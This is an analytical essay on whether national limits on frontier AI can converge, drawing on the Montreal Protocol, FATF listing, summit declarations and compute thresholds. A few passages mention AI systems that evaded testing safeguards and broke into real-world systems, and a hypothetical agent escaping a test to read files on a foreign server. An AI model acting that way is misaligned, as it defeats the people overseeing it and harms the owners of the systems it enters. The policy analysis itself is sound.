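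The following year, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from one South Korean island and one Japanese island to locate the source of much of the rise in emissions. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and made up at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The researchers found no significant increase elsewhere, but large parts of the world had no station close enough to detect one.

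*New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* describes a 2018 investigation in which the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found widespread illegal use of the gas among Chinese foam manufacturers. Chinese authorities closed some illegal production sites, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below their level before the increase. Foam made with the illegal gas may still contain as much as 112,000 tonnes that will leak out over the coming decades, but the ozone layer has probably avoided a substantial delay in its recovery.

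China had the same legal limit as every other party, but for several years some of its companies ignored it. The treaty's reporting system did not reveal this, since it relies on figures from governments. Scientists outside the system could detect the breach because CFC-11 stays in the air for about fifty years and has no natural source, but they published their finding about five years after the rise began. The Conversation (2019) notes that a larger monitoring network could have identified the source sooner.

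### Peer review and listing by the FATF

The leading industrial countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 because criminals could move money to whichever country had the weakest checks. Its 40 Recommendations include measures such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers. The Recommendations create no treaty duties, so the FATF can revise them without ratification. In 2018 and 2019, it extended them to cryptocurrency exchanges.

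Officials from other countries review each country's laws and then visit it. They judge separately whether the laws match the Recommendations and whether those laws work. If a country has serious gaps, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" and agree a plan of reforms with its government. The FATF puts the worst cases on a "black list" and asks governments to apply stricter checks or other countermeasures to them. Foreign banks may then charge more for transactions with a listed country or stop dealing with some customers there. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP.

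The Philippines shows how quickly a government can react to outside pressure. The FATF listed it in 2000 and threatened countermeasures unless it passed a law against money laundering by 30 September 2001. The president signed one on 29 September. The FATF judged the law inadequate and set another deadline for March 2003, and the government amended the law about a week before that deadline. The timing strongly suggests that the government was responding to the deadlines.

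The political scientist Julia Morse tested the effect of FATF listing across many countries. She found that listing between 2010 and 2015 led countries with weak laws to make financing terrorism a crime, largely because governments feared how banks and investors would react. The effect is hard to estimate, since the FATF lists countries because they have more to fix, and those countries might have improved anyway.

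FATF (2022) reviewed a decade of evaluations and judged that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its Recommendations. According to JD Supra, the figure was 36% in 2012. The comparison is rough because the FATF changed its standards and evaluation method in between, but an increase this large probably reflects a real change in national laws.

Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says* reports that about 52% of countries had the necessary laws for identifying the people who really own or control a company, but only 9% met the standard for effectiveness. At most about one in six of the countries with these laws could therefore have been using them effectively. According to an analysis on JD Supra, the 120 countries assessed had largely treated the changes as a box-ticking exercise.

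A government that mainly wants to get off the list will naturally start by passing a law. A parliament can do this before the next review, and a reviewer can compare the law's text with the Recommendations. Training investigators takes years, and their work is harder to assess because nobody knows how much laundered money they have missed.

Powerful countries have less to fear from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying who owns companies, but the FATF did not list it. Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners in 2021, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement.

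### Six conditions that favour convergence

The two cases suggest six conditions that make it easier to bring national rules together:

1. **A measurable object.** Others can check whether a country has met the limit.
2. **Few producers.** Governments have to control only a small number of companies.
3. **Substitutes.** People can give up the restricted activity without losing much.
4. **Costs for outsiders.** A country loses something by staying out or falling short.
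5. **Help for poorer countries.** A willing government can afford to comply.
6. **Fast updating.** Governments can change the rules as knowledge and technology change.

The table compares the two cases with the Paris Agreement, which has not produced uniform limits.

| Condition | CFCs | Money laundering | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable object | Yes | Laws yes, results poorly | Yes, for most emissions |
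| Few producers | Yes | No | No |
| Substitutes | Yes, for most uses | Not applicable | For some uses |
| Costs for outsiders | Trade bans | Listing | None in the agreement |
| Help for poorer countries | Fund pays agreed extra costs | Some training and advice | Some finance |
| Fast updating | Adjustments bind all parties | FATF revises its standards | Each country revises its own pledge |

Measurement is clearly not enough to make restrictions converge, because governments can measure most greenhouse gas emissions and still permit very different amounts. But it does seem to affect what converges. FATF reviewers can check laws more easily than results, and it is the laws that became more alike. This is better evidence than a comparison between treaties, because the countries and the threat of listing are the same for both laws and results. Comparing methyl bromide with CFCs is similarly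 good evidence that substitutes matter, because both came under the same treaty.

A small number of producers does not appear to be necessary for countries to adopt similar laws. Money laundering laws are similar across countries even though they apply to a huge number of banks and other businesses. A small number may still be necessary for the laws to have similar effects, which the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has mostly failed to achieve.

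Two pairs of conditions occurred together, and there are too few cases to separate their effects. The trade bans and the fund took effect at about the same time, so China's and India's decisions to join are evidence for the combined effect of the two measures but not for the effect of either alone. The small number of producers and the development of substitutes were also linked, because the large companies that made CFCs were developing the replacements. Harstad similarly argues that the Kyoto and Paris climate treaties provide too few observations to learn from without theoretical models.

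One model of climate agreements gives a reason to expect substitutes to matter. A country with plenty of renewable energy gains less by breaking its promise to limit emissions, so its promise is more credible. When compliance is hard to secure, the best agreement may even require countries to invest more in green technology than would otherwise be optimal. Similarly, a country whose factories had already switched to CFC-free equipment had little reason to return to CFCs.

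Fast updating probably depends on substitutes too. The parties were able to bring the CFC deadline forward because replacements arrived sooner than they expected. If none had appeared, the same procedure might have produced only delays and exemptions.

### Was ozone simply an easy problem?

Some critics argue, with good evidence, that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because the problem was easy, not because the treaty was well designed. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and it could hope to profit from selling replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would be worth many times its cost to the United States even if no other country did the same. In terms of the ten-country game, restraint cost the United States less than its own share of the benefit, so it had no incentive to free-ride.

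Restricting CFCs looked harder in 1987, when governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, than it does in hindsight. European governments opposed deep cuts, and manufacturers said they had no adequate replacements for many uses. Scientists had also not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer that appeared over Antarctica each spring, so governments agreed to only half the cut they later made. The treaty then helped make the problem easier, because a company that invested in a replacement knew that its customers in every country that had joined would soon have to stop buying CFCs.

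American self-interest also cannot explain why China and India joined the agreement. They had contributed little to the damage to the ozone layer and expected to need millions of cheap refrigerators. If they had stayed out and built their own CFC industries, they could have cancelled out much of the reduction elsewhere.

The critics are right that the Protocol began with unusual advantages, but it also created others. Its trade bans, fund and adjustments probably sped up a change that some companies had already begun to prepare for, and brought in countries that would otherwise have stayed out. The same provisions achieved less with methyl bromide, and would probably achieve even less for a technology that has no substitute and that its leading producers expect to become more valuable every year.

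## What states have agreed on AI, and how their rules differ

Since 2023 governments have signed a series of texts on artificial intelligence. In some, they accept that the most powerful systems could do catastrophic harm, but none of the texts limits how powerful a system may be. The enforceable rules are in national, state and EU laws, which apply to different systems and give regulators different powers.

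### Frontier AI and training compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is unremarkable in 2026. Legislators need a more stable test, and several have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model.

A common estimate for language models multiplies three numbers:

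**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. The computer performs about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 250 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore needs:

**6 × (250 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

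That is somewhat more than outside researchers estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The figure is convenient for regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it is only an indirect guide to what a model can do, since developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

### The Council of Europe convention

The strongest commitment on paper is a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. China has not signed.

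The convention requires parties to make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each party must declare when it joins whether it will apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures". This clause was a compromise between the EU, which wanted private companies included, and the United States and some other governments, which wanted them left out unless a state chose to include them.

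Two parties could therefore treat the same chatbot company differently. One might require the company to assess risks to human rights and keep records for people who want to challenge a decision, while the other might declare that its consumer law is adequate. The second party would be using discretion the text permits, though it would still have to address the risks somehow.

The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, as long as those activities comply with international law, and the convention does not cover national defence. Most research and development on AI systems not yet made available is also exempt. Each party must consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it itself considers incompatible with human rights.

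The convention enters into force three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after the signing ceremony, it had not met this low requirement.

### Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Political declarations have attracted more governments. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In the same declaration, they recognised that national approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which allowed them to adopt different rules.

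The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to setting a limit. Sixteen companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company sets its own threshold, much as each country sets its own target under the Paris Agreement. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, signed a statement saying they would work on proposals for thresholds before the following summit.

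The statement from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, set no thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little on national security.

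More than 80 countries and international organisations, including China and, once again, the United States and Britain, endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration is mostly about sharing the economic benefits of AI, and its safety provisions are voluntary.

### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel summarises evidence and may not prescribe policy. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

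These are commitments to talk and to read the same reports. They could narrow disagreements about risk, though governments acted very differently on the same evidence during COVID-19. In September 2026, the panel published a brief on AI safety and the risk of losing human control, which Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

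### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched an appeal at the United Nations. The official text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. It makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
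2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to expertise.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross "capability thresholds".

Press reports differ on who signed. The Next Web's *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (2026) counted 21 countries the day after the launch. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* counted 20 and described Singapore as the only Asian one. The Finnish president's list has 22 names, including both Finland's president and its prime minister and the president of the European Commission, so it covers 20 countries. These include Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, so Singapore was not the only Asian signatory. The count of 21 may include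 a country that joined a day later, since the text stayed open for signature, or may count Finland twice.

All the reports list the United States, China, Britain and France as non-signatories, and The Next Web also lists Japan and India.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Its signatories also ask companies for testing that only a government can make mandatory. Any of the twenty signatories could have announced a testing law for its own territory that day, but the Call does not require one. In the terms of the earlier game, the Call has almost no depth for those who signed it, and companies in countries that didn't sign would bear most of the cost of what it proposes. A defender could answer that small states can't regulate American or Chinese developers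 by themselves, so it is sensible for them to ask for an institution.

### The Paris Call

France organised its own declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, seven weeks later. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), six countries had signed it by 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies had also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as an early endorser, but Japan is not on the official list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting and, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

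US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also joined the discussion. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States still did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. This would help regulators, who now have trouble comparing one company's tests with another's. However, each country decides how strict its rules are, because developers are to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A company can therefore keep this promise fully while following demanding standards in one country and none in another that has not recognised any.

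Even the published wording differs between governments. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as the priorities that call for quick results. The Canadian government's copy of the same passage leaves out verification. Either government may have made a clerical error, or one may have published an earlier draft. The difference has no legal effect because the text is not binding.

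### The United States and China

The two countries that lead in AI have signed the vaguest texts together and stayed away from the more specific ones.

| Text | Form | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Declaration | Signed | Did not sign |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Treaty | Signed | Did not sign |
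| Paris summit, 2025 | Declaration | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Appeal | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Declaration | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

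The talks widened under President Trump. Senior officials met on 20 September 2026 and pledged further discussions on AI safety, The Straits Times reports. After Trump and Xi met later that week, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. By 11 November, Bessent had announced the launch of a new dialogue, according to a headline in Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026).

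The two countries can run an incident channel without agreeing on what either should restrict, which probably made it easier to accept. They still have to agree roughly on what counts as an incident. If an AI agent escapes a test in California and reads files on a server in Shanghai, both governments would presumably want to talk. If a company catches the agent before it gets outside the company's network, one government may consider that an incident and the other a successful test.

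Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him giving a narrower version, that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

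These versions differ widely. A ship's gun that fires by itself at an incoming missile would violate the first but not the last, since shooting down a missile does not launch a major operation. "Involved" is also as vague as "meaningful control", a term governments would have to define in any treaty on autonomous weapons.

China's reported account does not go as far as Bessent's. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That statement does not mention military decisions. None of these reports quotes a joint text. Until both governments publish one, it is safer to describe the Shenzhen agreement as an American report of a shared aim, and as weaker evidence than the 2024 statements.

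American policy that autumn was also mixed. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times story, reports that the Pentagon had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand its use of AI and drones. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, American diplomats in Geneva opposed negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. These actions don't contradict Bessent's narrow version, but they are hard to reconcile with the broad one.

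Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He said both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". When asked how this fitted with the race against China, Bessent said the two were very different matters and that "we must stay ahead" in the race. Three days before the meeting, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

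### One model under six sets of rules

Suppose a company in California has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and plans to offer it to the public worldwide. The table covers the main rules that could apply to it as a general-purpose model.

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a model | This model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it | Covered |
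| California | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety plans and model reports, report incidents | $1 million per violation | No recall power | Not covered |
| New York, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No recall power | Not covered |
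| South Korea | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus other criteria | Assess and reduce risks, report to the ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Minister can order a violation to stop | Only general duties, such as labelling AI output |
| China | A public service that can influence opinion or mobilise people | Pass a security assessment, register the algorithm, control content | Depends on the law broken | Regulators can suspend or block the service | Covered |
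| Britain | None specific to frontier AI | Voluntary testing by a government institute | None | None specific to frontier AI | Not covered |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute reaches a set threshold. The company developing it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The company can argue that the model is less dangerous than its training compute suggests, but the Commission can reject the argument. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for another year.

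The company trained the model in California, but the state's frontier AI act does not apply to it because the compute used so far is below the act's threshold. Later fine-tuning also counts toward the threshold, which the company would reach only after adding almost 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice what it has already used. New York's lawmakers first passed a bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they replaced most of it with text close to California's before it took effect.

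China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to models offered to the public there, regardless of the amount of compute. A company needs official clearance to offer the Chinese public a chatbot, even if the model is tiny. The rules don't cover a laboratory that trains a far larger model without offering it to the Chinese public.

Other laws regulate how a model is used, regardless of its size. Illinois has prohibited companies from offering AI therapy since August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A developer that breaks this law can still sell the same model for other uses.

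A model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would get more similar treatment. It would exceed the compute thresholds in the EU, California, New York and South Korea, and all four would expect its developer to do something about severe risks. But the penalties for refusing would still differ. If the developer had $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU could fine it up to $300 million. California could fine it $1 million for a violation, which is about an hour's revenue, and South Korea's maximum fine is about a minute's revenue.

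The smaller model may not stay less dangerous either. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a new model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would match one that had needed 10²⁶ about thirteen months earlier. California's rules would cover the older model but not the equally capable new one. The EU's rules would cover both, but new models could eventually fall below its lower threshold while matching older ones above it.

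The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Fortune (2026) nevertheless reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with federal export controls. A government without a recall power in AI law may therefore still be able to stop a model under a law written for another purpose, though possibly with less warning and fewer published criteria.

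### Which causes fit the differences

No agreement in force required these governments to use a particular threshold, test or penalty, so few of the differences between their rules can be failures to carry out a commitment. A country with no law on chemical weapons is usually in breach of a treaty, while a country with no law on frontier AI generally isn't. This explains why the rules could differ, but not why each government chose as it did, which is harder to establish.

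The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and the 10²⁶ in Biden's order measure the same quantity, so the gap between them is not a dispute over definitions. It could reflect different judgements of risk or different incentives. When EU legislators settled on their figure in late 2023, it was low enough to include the largest models then available. Biden's order set its figure above any known model because it was aimed at the next generation.

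Incentives could also explain this. The companies that reach these levels are mostly American, so a low threshold burdens Europe less. France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023 that developers of such models should regulate themselves under a code of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect at the time. The three countries were outvoted, or at least outbargained, which suggests that interests across the whole EU differed from those of its largest members. The public record doesn't show whether governments were following their interests or sincerely disagreed about the danger, because a government that wants to protect its industry will usually say that the danger is exaggerated.

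California, New York and South Korea all adopted the higher threshold, 10²⁶, from Biden's order after Trump had revoked the order. There is no scientific case for that exact number, so they most likely copied it, as with the COVID-19 measures of March 2020. Copying gave the three legislatures the same threshold without a treaty, but it did not align their penalties.

Domestic law best explains why governments differ in their power to stop a model. The EU built its AI Act on its product safety laws, which already let authorities recall dangerous products. China's regulators had long required approval for online services that could influence the public. US states are in a weaker position because companies can challenge their laws in court for burdening trade between states, and Congress can override them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI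 laws.

Still, California's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it covered models based on their cost and size without considering the risks of how people used them. Many of the companies it would have regulated are important to the state's economy and had lobbied against it. His veto message isn't enough to establish whether he was more concerned about risk or about these companies.

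The most convincing explanation for China's different trigger is that China and the United States disagree about which risks matter. The Chinese rules are strict about what a model may tell the public and cover information that could threaten the state. The American laws address large-scale deaths and damage. Each country is fairly strict about the danger it has chosen, so ranking one above the other would be misleading.

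The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models and has not done so. It may be trying to attract investment, waiting to see what the United States does, or satisfied with its testing institute. Prime Minister Andy Burnham now wants to broker a global agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, so the government seems unlikely to be indifferent to the risk.

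Regulators will learn about different AI incidents partly because their laws define incidents differently. California requires reports of a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, normally within 15 days. The EU's "serious incident" also includes serious harm to property or the environment and infringements of fundamental rights. An event could therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California, even if both regulators were equally worried about it.

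Incentives are the obvious explanation for why the United States stayed out of the Call for Control, and American officials come close to saying so. Trump said "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his administration's term for AI), and a government that believes this has much to lose from an institution that could slow its companies down. This also fits Rabitz's expectation that the states with the most capacity resist limits on a new technology. China's motives are less clear. It may have stayed out partly because it prefers the world AI cooperation organisation it proposed in July 2025, which would have its headquarters in Shanghai.

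California was the first American state to pass a law regulating frontier AI, even though it has more to lose than any other state, so incentives don't explain everything. But Anthropic, one of the companies covered, endorsed the law, and the others could accept it because it mostly required them to publish safety plans of the kind many of them had already promised in Seoul.

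## Which limits on AI development would have to be the same everywhere

The history of climate and pandemic agreements gives a reason to expect that national limits on AI will keep differing. The argument runs as follows:

1. Governments agreed that climate change and pandemics were dangerous but adopted very different limits.
2. AI resembles climate change and pandemics in the ways that made those limits differ.
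3. Governments will therefore adopt different limits on AI.

The first premise is true, but the second is harder to defend, and the conclusion doesn't specify which limits would differ. Two countries can have different rules on labelling chatbots with little consequence, but if they allow training runs of different sizes, the stricter country's limit may have almost no effect.

### How far AI resembles climate change

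Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* reports that the United Nations has compared AI to climate change, because the costs of dealing with either fall unevenly and poorer countries need help. It adds that the United States and China may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on emissions.

AI is closer to CFCs than to carbon dioxide in how few actors are involved. Billions of people cause carbon dioxide emissions, but only a few companies train frontier models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, says in its *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty that about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the treaty's drafters, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues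 (2025), estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research the treaty would restrict.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC needs. A few governments acting together could therefore stop most other countries from training a frontier model. No group of governments has similar control over fossil fuels. But companies have already sold many chips, and Scher and his colleagues expect the bottlenecks to loosen over time.

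Common limits are harder to achieve when a technology has military value. A country that stops developing AI while its rival continues might become easier to attack, whereas cutting emissions carries no such risk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report that American and Chinese lawmakers both seem to have backed away from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind the other country. A treaty between rivals can also end when one of them decides it wants the restricted weapon. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defence in 2002 so that it could build such defences.

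AI also changes faster than the ozone layer, which thinned slowly and fairly steadily (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Several generations of AI models could appear in a gap like the thirty months between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol.

Finally, experts disagree about the danger. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Climate scientists agree much more closely about what causes warming, yet governments still set very different limits on emissions, so better evidence about AI would not be enough to produce common limits on AI.

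AI thus resembles CFCs in its producers and supply chain, but it resembles an arms race in what governments hope to gain from it. The record of climate agreements is therefore weak evidence about whether countries could agree to limit AI. AI's military value is a stronger reason for pessimism. It is a reason to expect that neither the United States nor China will stop developing AI alone, but it doesn't rule out their stopping together.

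### If one country differs

Whether a limit needs to be the same everywhere depends on how much harm other countries would suffer if one country did not adopt it.

| Measure | Effect of one laxer country | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on large training runs | A developer there can build what the others have banned | The cap, in every country with enough chips to exceed it |
| Security of model weights | A thief can copy a model there and run it elsewhere | A minimum standard, wherever a company holds a dangerous model |
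| Tests before release | Its own users bear much of the risk, but some misuse crosses borders | Tests for the gravest dangers |
| Incident reports | Other countries learn less from its accidents | Definitions and format |
| Consumer rules | Most of the harm stays at home | Very little |

The minimum security standard for model weights, the parameters of a trained model, would have to be the same everywhere. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so the model is only as secure as its worst-protected copy. A government can require more than the minimum without harming anyone.

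Requirements to test models before release fall between limits that would have to be the same everywhere and limits that can differ by country. A country can require tests for every model sold on its territory, wherever the developer is based, and so protect its users from unreliable products. Such a rule does not protect them from a foreigner who uses an untested model to attack their hospitals. It also does not help if a system causes damage during training.

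Whether caps on training would have to be the same everywhere depends on what a government fears. If each large run carries a small, separate risk of disaster, as each laboratory did in the earlier pandemic example, a cap that leaves out one country in ten still removes most of the risk. But if any system above some level of ability would almost certainly escape human control, the same cap only delays the disaster until the country left out builds such a system.

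MIRI believes that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, so it wants the limit to apply everywhere. Someone who thinks each system poses only a small risk has good reason to support a cap among willing countries and worry less about the others.

### The case for letting rules vary

Sabel and Victor argue in *Fixing the Climate* that governments solve hard environmental problems by trying different solutions and spreading those that work. They consider the Paris Agreement at best an umbrella for such experiments. In an interview about the book (Barbera and Sabel, 2023), Sabel says that thirty years of attempts at uniform global solutions, such as a carbon tax, have failed, while efforts in particular industries have made progress.

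Sabel's explanation starts with a regulator who does not know what is technically possible and companies that know more but gain by keeping quiet. California's air regulator dealt with this by threatening car makers with a demanding standard, phased in over several years, and offering to review it with them regularly. Each company then had a reason to share what it knew before its competitors shaped the rule. Sabel calls the threatened standard a penalty default, a harsh rule that applies unless the parties work out a better one. A government could do the same with AI by announcing that, from a certain date, no company may release a frontier model without official approval, and offering to replace that rule with tests the companies help design.

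Sabel and Victor say penalty defaults need only a "thin consensus about goals", which is roughly what governments have on AI. But someone must be able to impose the penalty, as California could on car makers. Nobody can impose a default rule on the United States or China.

Sabel's main example is the Montreal Protocol. He disputes the usual view that the science was settled and substitutes were ready, and says that experts at the time expected to replace only about half the uses of the chemicals it restricted. Battistoni, in *We Need Political Not Technological Innovation*, finds the choice of example worrying and asks why Montreal's lessons have done so little for the climate in three decades. The Protocol doesn't clearly support either side, because it allowed a free choice of methods but set a common limit of zero for CFCs.

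A second argument for variation is that an equal cap would be unfair, because it would favour whoever is already ahead. MIRI's draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but lets people keep using existing models. An American company could therefore go on selling a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, while a newcomer in Brazil could not train one with even a fifth of that compute. Scher and his colleagues suggest offering such countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which would give them AI services but not an industry of their own.

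A common rule may also be mistaken. Villalobos and Maas warn that a single detailed treaty could lock in the rules on AI for decades, because multilateral treaties are so hard to amend. Training compute might turn out to be the wrong thing to limit, since developers have already found that a model can do better on hard problems if it uses more compute while answering. If every government restricts only training, they will all miss the same danger, and no country will have a different rule that could reveal the mistake.

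### Moving to a country with weaker rules

Sabel's interviewer, Filippo Barbera, raises the problem of leakage, asking whether penalty defaults work only when companies would find it expensive to leave. Sabel partly agrees, since a palm oil producer shut out of Europe and North America can still sell in poor rural markets in China or India. But he argues that these markets have low margins and use cast-off machinery, and that an ambitious country will not want to depend on them. He says China joined the Montreal Protocol because it could not otherwise export refrigerators to rich countries.

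This answer transfers only partly to AI. A developer that moved to escape a cap on training might soon have the best model in the world, rather than being stuck with old machinery and poor customers. It could also sell access to the model over the internet, which customs officers can't stop the way they can stop a refrigerator. But it would still need thousands of advanced chips, which the governments that control the supply could withhold. Leaving would therefore put the developer at a disadvantage for as long as those governments cooperated and no rival supplier caught up.

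The case for letting countries differ is strong for consumer rules, incident reports and most tests, where countries can learn from one another's failures with tolerable harm. It is much weaker for caps on training, at least for those who think a single failure could be irreversible.

### Two caps, ten times apart

Suppose that country A caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP and country B at 10²⁵. Both want to prevent the same thing, a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Suppose also that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is the historical average that Scher and his colleagues use. Developers can then legally train the dangerous model after this many years:

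**log(compute needed today ÷ cap) ÷ log 3**

Nobody knows how much compute such a model would need today, so the table gives three possibilities.

| Compute needed today | Legal in country A after | Legal in country B after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 months | 33 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 25 months | 50 months |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 50 months | 75 months |

In every row, B's stricter cap lasts 25 months longer. But B's citizens gain little from those months, because a terrorist can use the model from A against them. Meanwhile, B's companies have given up training runs that their competitors in A were free to conduct. The stricter cap delays the danger by 25 months only if A adopts it too.

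Even then, a fixed cap works only temporarily. To keep the dangerous model illegal, A would have to cut its cap by two-thirds each year, or almost 9% a month. If the countries reviewed the cap every three years, it would be 27 times too high by the end of each period. Changes under the Montreal Protocol normally require six months' notice, and even that delay would leave the cap 1.7 times too high.

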